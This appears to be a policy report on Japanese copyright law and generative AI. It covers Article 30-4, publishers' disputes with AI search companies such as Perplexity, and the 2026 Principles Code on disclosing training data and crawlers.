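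The signatories' argument is strong for the videos. Under Japanese law, a studio's failure to object does not entitle a company to publish a recognisable copy of an anime character. The argument is weaker for training, because Article 30-4 is an exception to the rule they invoke, and their statement does not mention it. To show that the training was also unlawful, they would need to argue that OpenAI had an enjoyment purpose, and a large number of close copies might support that claim.

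In its comments on the draft code (2026), the anti-piracy body CODA asked the government to make clear to AI companies that training is itself unlawful if it has an enjoyment purpose alongside analysis. But CODA preferred to see the code work in practice before turning to regulation or penalties. In the consultation before the AI bill, NAFCA had put more emphasis on recognising the people who supply the data.

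### The case for Article 30-4

The main defence of the article is that training does not use a work in a way that copyright is meant to restrict. A language model predicts which word is likely to come next, and it does not normally paste passages together. If it produces a close copy, the copyright owner can still sue, but she has to show that the output is similar to her work and depends on it. Courts would usually presume dependence if the work was in the training data, even if the user had never heard of it. The AI company may also be liable, particularly if its model often produces such copies and the company has done nothing to prevent them.

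Narihara thinks that if developers needed permission from every owner, the cost of finding and negotiating with them would make AI difficult to develop. He adds that Article 30-4 gives developers more certainty than the American doctrine of fair use, which courts apply case by case. The Japan Association of New Economy, 新経済連盟 (2024), wanted Japan to make the fullest use of the article, and told the agency that most AI developers respect robots.txt when they collect training data. NSK has since reported that several companies ignore robots.txt.

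The practical argument is stronger against requiring consent for every work than against requiring developers to respect refusals. A developer cannot write to millions of website owners, but its crawler can read each site's robots.txt file. The file has technical limits, and some works would drop out of the training data, but these problems are much smaller than the difficulty of negotiating with every owner.

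The argument about patterns also has a gap, because authors may lose customers to a model whose outputs copy none of their sentences. Most of the subcommittee held that the proviso does not cover this, since copyright does not protect creators from losing sales to outputs that share only their style or ideas. Several members disagreed, and the guidance records their view in its main text. Ueno agrees with the majority and worries that the minority's reading would discourage developers from building specialised models.

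Narihara discusses an American ruling on the same problem. In June 2025, a federal court in California found for Meta, which had trained its models on authors' books, because the authors had not produced evidence that the models harmed their market. But the judge thought that a flood of competing AI texts could count as harm, and that news might be especially vulnerable. Narihara expects the same issue to arise under the proviso.

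### Paying the media

Narihara accepts that AI companies should return some of their revenue to the media whose work trains their models, but he rejects a general duty to pay. He argues that a levy, like Japan's levy for private recording, is hard to justify in theory because Article 30-4 assumes that training does not normally harm the copyright owner. A levy would also be expensive to run and difficult to distribute fairly, and each newspaper or creator would receive little.

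Narihara would rather see AI companies sign contracts for the content they use. OpenAI has paid for content from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the *Financial Times*, among others, and since April 2025 the Japanese news agency Kyodo has supplied Google with current news for its Gemini app. He suspects that AI companies sign such deals abroad partly because they risk being sued. In Japan the risk is low, so developers have less reason to pay for content. He hopes the proviso will partly make up for this by encouraging newspapers to build databases for AI training and developers to license them.

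Because the proviso is uncertain, Narihara also suggests considering a new rule under which a developer who gets around a technical block would lose the protection of Article 30-4. This is close to what NSK asked for in December 2025. The newspaper in the example would then have a much simpler case, because it would no longer have to prove that it sells, or plans to sell, a particular kind of database. The rule could also help the newspaper in negotiations. Narihara thinks a dominant AI company that imposes a very low fee may be breaking competition law, but only where the newspaper has a copyright claim to bargain with.

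The government does not seem to be planning such an amendment. Its intellectual property secretariat, 内閣府知的財産戦略推進事務局, lists the treatment of training data among the new problems that AI raises. In *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*, Sekiguchi (2026) singles out three measures in the June 2026 plan: a transparency code for generative AI, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. NSK supported the code in its April 2026 presentation to the government's panel, but doubted that companies would follow it without penalties, and asked the government to move quickly towards legislation if they did not.

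## Finding out what was used and enforcing a refusal: AI search, lawsuits and the Principles Code

A newspaper can tell AI companies not to use its articles, but it has trouble finding out whether they comply. For example, a newspaper might disallow AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, then find a chatbot describing a local scandal in words very close to its report. The editors would suspect that the AI company took the article anyway, but only the company can see its data.

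On 21 April 2026 the newspaper association NSK told a government panel that a publisher in this position can try to block the crawlers, agree on a contract, or sue. NSK's slides list serious problems with each option. NSK hoped that the Principles Code, a voluntary code the government was then drafting, would ease some of these problems. The government adopted the code on 25 August.

### Why AI search worries publishers

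NSK's newest complaint is about AI search. A trained model can answer questions without looking up articles, but an AI search service retrieves web pages when a user asks something, and a model writes an answer based on them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the service use news published after the model was trained, including that morning's.

An ordinary search engine sends readers to the newspaper's website, but an AI answer may tell them all they want to know, so they never click on the link. This is known as "zero-click search". The commercial broadcasters' association told the panel that it hurts members, who rely mainly on advertising income, and could leave them without money for investigative reporting and disaster coverage. The harm is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the association's slides contain no figures on lost visitors or income.

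AI search also raises a different legal question from training, because Article 30-4 lets developers copy works for analysis, whereas a search answer shows text to a reader. According to the minutes of the panel, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), NSK argued that a service needs permission if it uses more than the "minor" portions that copyright law allows. NSK also thought a service that bypasses robots.txt may be infringing copyright.

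NSK had published a statement on AI search the day before the hearing. Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules on AI Search Services* (2026) reports that NSK called these services structurally prone to collecting content without permission and complained that AI companies ignore news organisations' refusals. "There is a limit to what the rights-holder can do," NSK wrote. It again asked for a legal duty to respect refusals, and warned that freeriding would force news outlets to cut coverage.

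### Blocking the crawlers

Each crawler is supposed to identify itself by a name, its "user agent", when it requests a page. The newspaper lists these names in its robots.txt file to ask the crawlers to stay out, but the file cannot block them, and NSK says some AI companies ignore it.

Even a company that respects the file can be hard to keep out. If it doesn't publish its crawler's name, the newspaper can't list it, and NSK reports that some crawlers disguise themselves. Some companies also control ordinary search and AI search through the same setting, so the newspaper has to choose between letting the AI use its articles and disappearing from the search results that bring it readers. Panel member Tamura wanted the Code to deal with this problem explicitly.

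An AI company may also buy the articles from a data-collection firm without visiting the site itself. The newspaper would then have to identify and block the crawler of a firm it may never have heard of.

A clearer technical signal for refusing AI training may come. The software industry group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the panel that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is discussing one. NSK is less hopeful because it isn't certain that new tools will work or become standard.

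### Contracts and lawsuits

A contract would pay the newspaper and leave the AI company with nothing to hide, but NSK argues that companies have little reason to pay for articles they can collect for free. Newspapers also find it hard to negotiate when they don't know how a company uses their articles, and the largest AI companies have far more bargaining power. CODA, which had been in talks with OpenAI about Sora 2, compared itself to a Little League team facing a major-league club. It expected the American developers to soon refuse to negotiate at all.

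The newspaper Yomiuri sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, on 7 August 2025, and two other newspapers, Asahi and Nikkei, followed on 26 August. Yomiuri alleged that Perplexity had taken about 120,000 of its articles without permission to answer users' questions. Asahi and Nikkei alleged that it had copied and stored their articles despite robots.txt, and that some of its answers wrongly attributed false information to them. Each newspaper sought about 2.2 billion yen in damages and an end to the copying. On 1 December Mainichi, Sankei and the news agency Kyodo sent Perplexity letters of protest, and 48 of Kyodo's member companies issued a protest statement.

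When the panel met in April 2026, these were still among the few lawsuits in Japan against AI companies, and NSK reported no ruling in any of them. A panel member asked whether the existing procedures for gathering evidence were enough. NSK replied that the newspapers had needed a lot of time and staff to collect and analyse evidence before they could file. It added that there were many other suspicious companies and that choosing which one to sue was also expensive.

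Japanese law offers some help. A lawyer can send questions to the other side before or during a lawsuit, ask the bar association to make an inquiry, or ask the court to order the release of documents. Eleven AI start-ups, including ABEJA, argued at the panel's next hearing that these procedures are sufficient (minutes in AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2026). A court or bar association can judge whether a request is justified, and rights holders around the world have sued without any special disclosure from AI companies.

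The procedures are most useful once a publisher knows whom to sue, but NSK has a long list of suspects and little information about any of them. The book publishers' association added that the small number of lawsuits does not mean there are few disputes, because many rights holders give up when they cannot afford to go to court.

Foreign companies create a further difficulty. Tatsuhiro Ueno, also on this panel, asked whether Japanese copyright law applies if a company trains its model abroad. NSK answered that some foreign companies have never heard of the 2024 guidance on AI and copyright, while others know it but are unsure whether Japanese law binds them.

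### What companies publish under the Principles Code

The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* covers companies that develop or provide generative AI for the public, including foreign companies whose services people in Japan can use. It leaves out pure research, systems that a business builds for a client using only that client's data, and systems that are extremely unlikely to produce infringing content.

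The Code is soft law. It is based on "comply or explain", a method from corporate governance in which a company either follows a principle or says publicly why it doesn't. A company that accepts the Code posts a declaration on its website, notifies the Cabinet Office, and reviews its answers every year. The Cabinet Office lists these companies but does not check their answers or respond to questions from outsiders.

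Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of its model, training data and crawlers. The outline should give the crawlers' names, purposes and collection periods, and include any crawlers run by other firms. The company also reports what it does to protect intellectual property, for instance whether it respects paywalls and robots.txt, avoids pirate sites, keeps training logs and has a contact point for rights holders.

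The crawler names would help the newspaper most, because it could add them to its robots.txt file. The other information may be of little use. In the sample answers that accompany the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency* (the Code), the entry for web crawling is a single word, "Conducted". Another sample, showing how to explain a refusal, has a company cite a confidentiality clause for not naming the firm that licensed it a model.

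Under Principle 2, people can ask whether a company's data includes a particular web address if they are in a lawsuit, mediation or similar proceedings, or are preparing for one. Their lawyers can ask too. Principle 3 gives a similar right to users who have generated something with the AI and found a work like it online. They have to send the output and the prompt, and promise not to use the answer to start legal proceedings. The newspaper therefore couldn't get around the conditions of Principle 2 by generating a copy of its own article and asking as a user.

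### Asking about one article

To use Principle 2, the newspaper would tell the AI company that it is preparing a lawsuit. It would explain why it wants the information and promise not to use it for anything else. It would also give the web address of its report on the scandal and describe the chatbot's suspiciously similar answer. The company should reply within a reasonable period, but there is no fixed deadline. The company may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this does not discourage people from asking.

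The editors want to know whether the company used their report, but they can expect to learn at most whether it collected data from their website. In the Code's model case, a creator sends the address of the page showing her work and asks whether the site's whole domain was on the crawler's list or among the sources of third-party data. A footnote excludes questions about whether the work itself was collected. The English translation of this footnote is hard to follow, but the Japanese draft of 18 August is clear.

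ABEJA had explained to the panel why it is difficult to confirm whether a single page was used. A developer gives the crawler the address of a newspaper's front page, and the crawler follows the links from there, downloading what it finds. The developer has a list of front pages but usually no record of every article. The developer may also discard half of the downloaded pages before training, so even a full record of downloads would not show which pages were used for training. New software could record the addresses in future, at considerable cost, but it couldn't supply the missing records of past downloads. ABEJA conceded that, leaving trade secrets aside, a company could say whether a domain was on its list.

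If the chatbot runs on another company's model and its provider cannot answer, the provider should at least name the developer. The newspaper would then have to send the developer a new request.

If the developer confirms that the newspaper's domain was on its list, this shows that it had access to the site, but not that it copied the report. Tamura noted that Japanese courts already tend to infer copying when two works are closely similar, and that evidence of access strengthens the inference. The answer would help the newspaper more if the articles came from a data supplier, which it could hardly discover by itself. It would help very little for a novelist who posts her stories on a large platform, because thousands of other writers share the domain.

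It is also uncertain how far Principle 2 helps against AI search. Principle 1 explicitly includes the types of data used for RAG, but Principle 2 refers to data used for "training or validation" and does not mention RAG. A company might therefore argue that Principle 2 does not cover pages it retrieved only to answer a question.

The company may also decline to answer. The Code does not require anyone to reveal trade secrets or information about safety and security, although companies should first consider a request sincerely and discuss it. A company that gives grounds for saying an answer is technically impossible has done enough to "explain". If the company would be the opponent in the legal proceedings, it may consider its legal strategy when deciding how to respond.

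This last allowance matters because the company that receives the request is often the one the newspaper wants to sue. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents companies on both sides of the debate, had told the panel that nobody should expect a company to volunteer evidence against itself, and the final text does little to address that objection.

### The industry's objections

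The government received 2,161 comments on its first draft between December 2025 and January 2026. Many companies worried about trade secrets. BSA added that attackers could adapt their methods if they knew how a company had trained its model. Some companies did not want to publish the names of their crawlers, because website owners could then see who was collecting which data. Ueno pointed out that the names of search crawlers are often public already. BSA was still discussing with its members what they could disclose.

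NSK considered the disclosures modest. People who make requests must limit how they use the answers, and a company that would suffer real harm can explain itself instead of disclosing. The recording industry, however, worried that companies would decide privately what counts as a trade secret, leaving the Code without practical effect.

The second complaint was cost. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) wrote that answering individual requests at scale would be a substantial burden. The electronics association JEITA said that companies would have to set up contact points and might have to change their internal rules. ABEJA pointed out that start-ups often have no trained lawyer, yet would have to verify who owns a copyright. NSK replied that requests also cost rights holders money, so they are unlikely to ask about everything, and that a contract could be cheaper for both sides.

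BSA and JEITA also argued that a model does not store its training data, so nobody can trace an output back to one web address. This is a good objection to a rule requiring such tracing, but Principle 2 only concerns what was in the data, and ABEJA's point about missing records is more relevant to that. BSA wanted courts to judge infringement by the output. Panel member Okumura answered that courts may also need to know what went into the model.

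JEITA warned that the most conscientious companies would bear most of the burden, since others could ignore the Code. It wanted low-risk services exempted and the disclosure requests reconsidered. NSK and the broadcasters shared the concern, especially about foreign companies, but the broadcasters wanted the government to name or penalise companies so that foreign firms would comply.

### What the final text changed

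Both sides got some of what they wanted.

| Request | Made by | Result in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Include data used for AI search in the outline | NSK | Yes, by type of data |
| Allow questions about a particular work | NSK, CODA | No |
| Count people who are only considering a lawsuit as "preparing" one | NSK | Not settled |
| Remove the limit to data that a company can easily check | International recording industry | No |
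| Penalise foreign companies or name them | Broadcasters | No |
| State that companies need not reveal trade secrets | BSA, Japan Intellectual Property Association | Yes |
| Cover fewer companies | BSA, JEITA | Yes, in part |
| Delete Principles 2 and 3 | BSA, JEITA | No |

The government also dropped a special exception for open-source software, which the Japan Intellectual Property Association had called unfair. The first draft cited the European Union's AI Act as a model, but the final text does not. ABEJA had called the comparison wrong because, under the EU law, developers give technical details to the authorities and to companies that build on their models, not to the general public, and because the law contains nothing like Principles 2 and 3.

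Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, thinks the final version of the Code gives companies clearer limits on what to disclose and more substance to the duty to explain. For example, a company that says it has no system for answering requests must also say when it will have one. A company must also explain why its terms of service contain a clause that overrides the Code, rather than merely point to the clause.

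BSA welcomed the narrower scope in its comments of 20 August, but still wanted the government to delete Principles 2 and 3. It objected that the Code does not define the "necessary grounds" for saying that an answer is technically impossible. This vagueness could also hurt publishers, because a company might explain very little.

In April NSK had called the draft an important step forward. But it doubted that companies would comply, partly because it strongly suspected that several services, mostly foreign, were already disregarding the 2024 guidance. It wanted the government to try pressing foreign companies to comply and making compliance a condition for subsidies before turning to legislation. The final text contains no condition on subsidies, only a statement that the government will take appropriate measures if necessary, which may include revising the Code.

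The broadcasters also supported the Code, but thought it relied too much on companies' goodwill because nobody reviews their answers. They also wanted the Code to work because of fake videos. After an earthquake in western Japan, someone posted a fake video of cracks in the Tottori sand dunes, and broadcasters and the prefecture had to warn the public. Principle 1 of the Code asks companies to report whether they use watermarks or similar methods to show where content comes from.

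Panel member Fukui feared that large foreign companies would accept the Code and then offer only formal explanations. He thought that even a minimal change in the law could make the Code much more effective.

It is too early to tell who is right. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported on 1 September that the government planned to start accepting companies' responses around the autumn, and named no company that had already signed up. The government's list will show which companies say they accept the Code, but a newspaper will still have to compare their statements with the visits in its own server logs to find out whether they respect robots.txt. Those logs won't show articles that a company bought from someone else.
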